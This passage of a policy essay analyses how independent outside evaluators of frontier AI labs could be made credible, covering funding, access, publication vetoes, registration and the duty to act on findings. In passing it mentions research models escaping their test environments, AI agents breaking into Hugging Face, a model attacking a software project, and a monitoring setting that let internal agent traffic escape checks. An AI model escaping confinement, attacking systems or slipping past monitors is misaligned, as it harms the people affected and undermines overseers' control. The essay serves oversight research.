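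But a register can only show that a result is missing. Oostrom's data contain results for 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. A 2020 estimate that Oostrom cites put compliance with the US reporting law below 50%, and the government had never fined anyone for breaking it.

Rules on disclosing publication agreements have had a smaller effect. The journal editors' committee advises authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish. In Kasenda and colleagues' sample, 71 of the 268 articles (26%) mentioned an agreement, compared with none of the earlier Danish articles. That is an improvement, but the table above shows how reliable those statements were.

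### Which lessons apply to AI

None of these effect sizes can be applied to AI labs, because many AI risks have no legal limit and, as Cotra points out, no settled method of measurement. In Gujarat, by contrast, a second team could sample the same outlet a few days later and compare the reading with a legal limit, and psychiatric trials use standard scales for symptoms.

Repeat checks suffer most from this difference. Suppose two honest evaluators each have an 80% chance of reaching the right verdict on a model, and their errors are independent. They will disagree

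2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

of the time. A scheme that treated every disagreement as a sign of dishonesty would punish a lot of honest work. If it also paid evaluators for matching the second opinion, they would learn to give the conventional answer, which is dangerous in a field where the conventional answer may be wrong.

However, many useful questions about AI labs are more like a pollution reading, because a second team with access to the same records could check the answers. Examples include whether Anthropic's biological weapons filters ran on every contractor's chats, whether last week's jailbreak still works on the version that OpenAI released, and how much of a model's internal use the monitors covered. An inspection scheme could sensibly start with such questions and leave the harder judgments about overall risk to open debate.

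Taking the choice of evaluator away from the lab would be worthwhile even without an agreed measure, because evaluators would no longer be rewarded for leniency. It would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, where the regulator had dozens of audit firms to choose from. Few organisations can evaluate an advanced model, and they need weeks to learn how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues anticipate a similar learning problem in financial auditing and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A fixed term would also stop a lab from dropping an evaluator after one bad report. METR and Transluce decline labs' money, but this doesn't stop labs from choosing their evaluators, and the Gujarat experiment can't show how much refusing payment achieves on its own.

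Concern for their reputations may not keep a small group of well-known evaluators honest. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but say recent American history shows this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. The credit rating agencies were few and well known before the financial crisis, yet they overrated mortgage securities.

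The lessons about publication rights need the least adjustment for AI, since a veto affects a report on a chatbot in the same way as a report on a drug. Kasenda and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators should publish the contract clauses instead of describing them. An assurance of independence is poor evidence even from respected academics, and the undeclared company ties in social media research suggest that technology researchers are no more forthcoming than doctors.

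Trial registration would partly work for AI evaluations. Evaluators could record in advance which model they will test, for whom and on what question, even without agreement on how to measure risk. Committing to outcome measures in advance would be harder and sometimes harmful, because good investigators follow up surprises, as METR did with Anthropic's answer about chain-of-thought training. A register could allow for this if evaluators marked which findings came from planned questions.

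Enforcing registration is the bigger difficulty. Medical journals could require it because companies and academics wanted to publish in them. An AI lab can publish test results in its own system card without an editor's approval. Evaluators could collectively refuse to do unregistered work, but a lab would need only one willing evaluator, just as a drug company needs only one willing medical school. A legal duty on labs to register evaluations would be more reliable, if someone fined the labs that ignored it.

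Evidence from the Gujarat plants also suggests that accurate reports change a company's behaviour mainly when it expects a penalty. Penalties are harder to apply to AI labs because there is no equivalent limit for a regulator to enforce. A regulator could still penalise a lab for more easily defined failures, such as releasing a model before an evaluator has finished testing it or not responding to a serious finding.

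## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Gujarat researchers could compare hundreds of factories under two sets of audit rules. There are only nine well-documented partnerships with AI labs and platforms, and they differ in many ways at once. The table compares them on scope, access, money, publication and action. The last column shows whether the outsiders published something the company had reason to dislike.

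| Arrangement | Who set the scope | What outsiders saw | Who paid, and who could end it | Who controlled publication | Who had to act | Unwelcome finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2020 election study | Academics, but Meta could reject designs | Code and results, no raw user records | Meta covered costs; academics took no pay | Academics | Nobody | Yes |
| OpenAI and MIT's chatbot trial | Both together | Chats that OpenAI had stripped of personal data | OpenAI supplied the chatbots and supports MIT separately | Not disclosed | Nobody | Yes, a mild one |
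| Chatbot Arena | Visitors wrote the questions; labs chose which variants to enter | Answers from public and unreleased models | Investors and, since 2025, labs as customers | Arena, but labs could withdraw variants | Nobody | A mild rebuke of Meta |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, on commission from OpenAI | Answers from any lab's models | OpenAI | Epoch for scores, OpenAI for its own role | Nobody | OpenAI's role, disclosed late |
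| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's own reports, then one question about research speed | Internal reports and data, some staff | Donors, plus free tokens; Anthropic can end access | METR; Anthropic had a veto at first and can still redact | Nobody | Yes |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI with each assessor | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI offers pay, some decline; short terms | Assessors, subject to redaction and delay | Nobody, though a board committee receives Transluce's findings | Not yet |
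| UK AISI | AISI | Unreleased models with reduced safeguards, no training records | Taxpayers; labs can withdraw access | AISI, on mostly secret terms | Nobody | Yes |
| US CAISI | CAISI, under the commerce secretary | Unreleased models with reduced safeguards | Taxpayers; labs can withdraw access | Secret | Nobody, though the Commerce Department can | Mainly through labs' own accounts |
| EU data access (Article 40) | Researchers, within "systemic risks" | Data the regulator orders | Researchers' funders; only the regulator can end it | Researchers | Nobody, though the Commission can fine | None from non-public data by September 2026 |

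### Which arrangements turned up something unwelcome

Outsiders clearly published an unwelcome finding in four of the nine cases. Meta's partners reported that its algorithm widened the gap between the news that liberals and conservatives saw. MIT linked heavy ChatGPT use to worse outcomes, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and AISI described how Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, a one-off that the table leaves out, also produced an unwelcome finding.

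In all of these cases, the outsiders wrote or helped write the report, and they had seen something that a paying customer could not. None of them depended on the company for funding, although MIT had a grant programme and METR had free tokens. The cases differed in other ways, including what the company could block. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's harshest review, and Meta could reject study designs.

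Some arrangements have better terms but have produced less. CAISI takes no lab money and can test unreleased models on classified computers, yet the public hears about its findings mainly from the labs. Article 40 gives researchers the strongest rights in the table, but regulators approved no applications for non-public data in its first eleven months. OpenAI's assessors can describe their terms, but they have only just started. So a partnership can have independent funding, legal backing or openness about its terms without yet producing any awkward public findings.

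Nine cases can't support firm conclusions, especially when METR appears in two of them. Labs also chose most of their partners and may have offered generous terms when they had little to fear. And a partnership that reports nothing bad may have found nothing bad. With the invented figures used earlier, a good evaluator who is free to publish gives a clean report on 69% of models. That evaluator would give three clean reports in a row

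0.69³ ≈ 33%

of the time. It would take eight in a row to bring the chance down to

0.69⁸ ≈ 5%.

No AI partnership has published eight comparable reports, so a run of good news cannot yet show that an evaluator is captive.

### Scope and access

Evaluators' control over the scope of a review looks helpful but not necessary. METR mostly reviewed arguments that Anthropic had written, and still found serious faults in them. Its freedom to ask follow-up questions partly made up for its lack of control over the agenda. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending that freedom by giving evaluators any information they request unless the lab has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. Under this rule, Apollo's dispute with OpenAI would at least have started from Apollo's request instead of OpenAI's offer.

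Choosing the questions gives a partner little independence if it lacks the means to answer them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that researchers who designed the tests but relied on others for computing power, data, funding or access to models never had more than partial independence. In a joint exercise by government institutes from several countries, Kenyan staff wrote tasks on fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. MIT was in a similar position when it advised on the survey for OpenAI's study of its own users.

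Deep access does seem necessary for findings about what happens inside a lab. During a three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, METR discovered that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify traffic from Anthropic's internal AI agents, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Nobody could have found it by testing a public chatbot. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that people outside the labs also had no way to discover, reproduce or verify the incidents in which research models escaped their test environments. Hugging Face is an exception because it noticed its own break-in, though it could not have reconstructed what OpenAI's agents were trying to do.

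Researchers can find ways to study public products without special access from the company. Singh and colleagues counted Meta's hidden models by asking anonymous chatbots who had trained them, and the team that studied X's feed used a setting any user could change.

### Why access is not evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) examines how to ensure that outsiders' access to labs' operations produces useful results. Its title is a useful warning about the promises labs made in September 2026. An evaluator with a desk, a laptop and a staff pass still has to measure something relevant to the claim that people care about.

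In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading AI evaluations as scientists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. In its November assessment, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving on a benchmark index. This supports a claim about well-specified tasks, but gives weaker support to the claim that AI is speeding up research as a whole. For that claim, METR relied on judgment and on evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted.

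Better measurement would help, but the science is still at an early stage. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra points out that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify.

The small number of evaluators makes this worse. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, investigated OpenAI's agents, become one of OpenAI's four assessors, and agreed to review AISI's own incident. If METR overlooks a type of problem, several checks that appear separate may all miss it. Its investigation at OpenAI also shows how limited its capacity is. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research had six days on site, could not query the model involved, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The scarcity of evaluators does give METR some bargaining power, because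 a lab that dismissed it would struggle to find an equally respected replacement.

Working inside a lab can expose an evaluator's methods. If the lab sees the test questions, it can train its next model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and labs need privacy from each other, and that without privacy for evaluators, readers may find it hard to trust their independence or results.

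### Money, jobs and the next invitation

The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to want evaluators whom the company neither chooses nor pays. In the AI cases, independent money looks helpful but insufficient, because the lab also controls access, which donors cannot buy. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a critical post on LessWrong, describes evaluators as the labs' subordinates who "depend on access to their APIs". That is too harsh on METR, given its October review, but METR itself links some omissions from the Frontier Risk Report to its need for good relations with labs.

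Adan and colleagues sensibly count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but credits from a technology company as only partly so, since the company may withdraw them. By that standard, METR's donations are secure, but its free tokens could be withdrawn.

Several proposals would make evaluators less dependent on the labs they examine. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that labs pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, making the first contributions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, because labs still test their own models or choose who does. If each lab could still choose its evaluator, evaluators paid from a common fund would still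 have an incentive to be lenient.

Money is also easier to trace than careers. Bak-Coleman, who also co-wrote the study of industry ties in social media research, reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that one person who worked on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The paper cites METR's own disclosures for this. METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, but it would have done better to take that person off the assessment. Charnock and colleagues note that senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. A similar rule would be a small burden on a lab, though it might make specialists, who are already scarce, less willing to become evaluators.

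### Publication and protection from retaliation

A lab with a veto over publication may still let an unwelcome finding appear, as METR's October review shows. But even an unused veto limits what readers can infer, because they see only the reports the lab chose not to block. Oversight therefore requires that the lab have no veto. The nearest thing to a substitute is permission to announce that a review is under way, which Anthropic gave METR.

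Nothing seems to replace an evaluator's right to describe the terms of its agreement with a lab. Epoch's freedom to publish FrontierMath scores didn't make up for its silence about OpenAI's involvement. This right is also the easiest for a lab to grant, because the evaluator can say that something was left out without revealing what it was.

Protection from retaliation is the hardest feature to assess, because no evaluator is known to have lost access over a bad report. But labs can easily retaliate. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that researchers need accounts to study AI products and that companies can restrict those accounts. OpenAI dismissed an employee who had been dealing with evaluators, and Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests after a serious incident, though it had a good safety reason. Publicity has probably protected METR and AISI so far, but a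 legal right to continued access would protect them much better.

### Someone obliged to act

Nobody in the nine cases had a duty to act on a finding, so such a duty is clearly not necessary for getting a fault published. The best evidence on what happens after publication comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 of the 1,120 findings in these reports as adverse and potentially hazardous, and 179 of those met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

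That is a demanding standard. A lab that fixes a fault quietly, or fixes it and doesn't credit the evaluator, counts as not responding. If labs had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the true rate of response would be

(25 + 77) ÷ 179 ≈ 57%

instead of 14%. Nobody outside the labs knows which figure is nearer the truth, and that ignorance is a problem in itself. The researchers also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

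Embarrassment can push an organization to fix a problem it has no formal duty to fix, if the fix is easy. Arena changed its rules after public criticism, and Epoch promised to be open with its contributors. Embarrassment worked less well at OpenAI, which was slow to act on MIT's findings. It would be unwise to rely on it at all when the fix would delay a release or make a lab lose its lead.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee be responsible for the lab's response, that the lab publish a plan for following the recommendations, and that unresolved concerns go to the board and, as the practice matures, to government. Illinois has gone further than California or New York. Charnock and colleagues note that its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance with the law. The developer still picks the auditor, as factories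 did under Gujarat's old system.

### Universities, nonprofits and governments compared

Universities are the partners best able to withstand a dispute with a company. A professor who offends one keeps a salary and can study something else, and journals readily publish results that embarrass companies. But academics usually see a product and its users rather than a lab's internal records, and they are slow. Meta's academic partners published their first papers more than two and a half years after the election they studied. Companies have also limited the scope of academics' work the most, by deciding which experiments they could run.

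Nonprofits have had the deepest access to the labs and publish fastest. METR published its assessment of Anthropic a week after finishing its work there. Nonprofits also have the most to lose from a dispute with a lab, because most of their work is testing the leading labs' models. Donors can keep them solvent but can't get them access to the labs.

Government institutes do not depend on lab fees or donors, and they can often choose their own tests. AISI has published findings as awkward as any nonprofit's. Only governments can compel a lab to act, but they also have the strongest reasons of their own for secrecy. Citizens have a legal route to government records, but not to those of a lab or a nonprofit. In September, a freedom-of-information request by the group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages about the US testing framework, though Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework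 has been partly revealed* that they revealed it only "very partly".

Nonprofits, universities and governments have different weaknesses as partners, which is an argument for using all three. A nonprofit could find a fault inside a lab, academics could check whether it harms users, and a regulator could order the lab to fix it. At present, nobody is responsible for passing findings from one to the next.

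### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, six days after Altman's pledge, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what embedded evaluation would need to be credible. The number later passed 200, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They also include one METR employee and senior staff of Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum. Some signatories therefore wrote conditions they would work under themselves, though they also know the problems well for that reason.

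No current agreement clearly meets all five conditions.

1. Independence: evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Labs do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. METR and Transluce come close. Goodfire is doubtful, because it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it.
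2. Differing viewpoints: a lab embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face, but it has announced employee-like access only for METR. OpenAI has four assessors working on four separate questions, so none of them checks another's answer.
3. Transparency: evaluators can describe their methods, access and terms, speak to the board without a filter, and publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process on narrow grounds. METR, Apollo and Transluce can all describe their terms, and Transluce can go straight to OpenAI's safety committee. But Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence.
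4. Protection from retaliation: evaluators are safe from vengeful lawsuits and can count on funding after a bad report. Donors go some way towards the second half for METR and Transluce. The EU's code of practice contains a promise not to retaliate, but only for evaluations of released models.
5. Access equal to that of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. METR comes closest at Anthropic. At OpenAI, Transluce and Apollo both fall well short of it.

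The forum published the older standard, AEF-1, in December 2025 for use in individual evaluations. According to Adan and colleagues, it requires that evaluators have at least open-ended use of the model, enough computing power and time to explore, and control over scope, methods and the presentation of results. METR used the AEF-1 checklist for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use it at OpenAI. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 look incompatible with the standard, because they require the lab's written approval for publication, which gives the lab a say in how the results are presented.

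Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is full of loopholes. Its employment question covers only whether staff "simultaneously work for" the lab or its direct competitors, so it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then helped with the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention his earlier job there. AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, a year and a half before Goodfire became OpenAI's assessor, though nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

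A few extra lines in the checklist would fix most of this. Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 can't stop a lab from using future access as leverage. No form that an evaluator fills in can fix this more fundamental problem, because the lab controls access.

### The case for looser terms and some secrecy

Labs can refuse terms they dislike as long as the arrangements are voluntary. Charnock and colleagues, who favour embedded evaluators, concede that a well-meaning lab that admits them could face lawsuits and bad publicity that a lab admitting nobody would avoid. Courts can also demand an evaluator's records, as when one ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

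An invented example shows when strict terms are worth the risk. Suppose loose terms bring out 40% of serious faults at every lab, and strict terms bring out 80% at labs that accept them. Strict terms then reveal more if over half of the labs with serious faults accept. The trouble is that those labs have the most reason to refuse. If six labs in ten accept but only three in ten of the faulty ones do, strict terms reveal

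0.3 × 80% = 24%

of serious faults, compared with 40% under loose terms. This is a good argument for accepting modest terms in a first pilot, and a better one for making strict terms compulsory, since a lab can't refuse a legal requirement. The details of that requirement would matter a great deal. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

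Labs also have reason to worry about whether evaluators can keep their secrets safe. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, and treated both incidents as near-misses. Evaluators who hold a lab's secrets on their own computers would be attractive targets. Having them work on the lab's premises reduces that risk, which is one of the better arguments for embedding them.

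Some secrecy protects the public directly. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding hazardous details such as data on chemical or biological weapons and techniques for defeating safeguards. Few people would object to withholding those details. Most of the hard cases involve commercial secrecy, including Anthropic's November redactions, which METR says the company made to avoid speeding up other developers. That reason weakens as competitors catch up, so an expiry date for the redactions would make sense.

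### Judging a press release

Suppose an invented lab, Larkfield AI, announces the following:

> Larkfield AI is proud to launch a three-year, $12 million partnership with the University of Westmere on the safety of advanced AI. Professor Dana Okoro, a world authority on trust in machines, will lead a team of ten. The team will have unprecedented access to our latest models, including one version before its release. A joint steering committee will agree on research topics each year. Researchers will be free to publish in the journals of their choice, after a 60-day review to protect confidential information. "Independent scrutiny is at the heart of everything we do," said Larkfield's chief executive. Larkfield will consider the team's findings carefully.

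Larkfield's funding comes to $400,000 a year for each member of the team, enough for people's jobs to depend on it. This only partly answers the question of who pays, because Larkfield doesn't say whether it can stop paying after a bad first year.

Readers cannot answer any of the five questions from Professor Okoro's reputation or the chief executive's remark, because both would be the same even if the contract let Larkfield suppress every result.

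The word "unprecedented" gives no indication of how much access the university has, since the university may have had none before. Access to "one version before its release" is specific but modest. It leaves out training records, internal test results and conversations with staff, and it could begin two days or six months before release.

The sentence about the steering committee partly addresses scope. A reader would need to know who has the casting vote, because a committee split evenly between the two sides lets Larkfield block any topic it dislikes.

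"Free to publish" is the most appealing phrase in the announcement, but it deserves the most suspicion because Larkfield hasn't disclosed who decides what is confidential, or whether the team may tell readers that something is missing. The drug trials that Kasenda and colleagues studied are a warning, since most of the articles that reported no publication constraints came from trials that had some.

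The promise to consider findings carefully does answer the last question. Nobody has to act.

If the team found that the unreleased version deceived its users, the public might read about it in a journal a year or more later, or might never hear of it. The announcement allows for either. Larkfield has described a well-funded research grant that could produce good work, but it isn't evidence that Larkfield's models are safe. The university could change that most quickly by publishing the contract.
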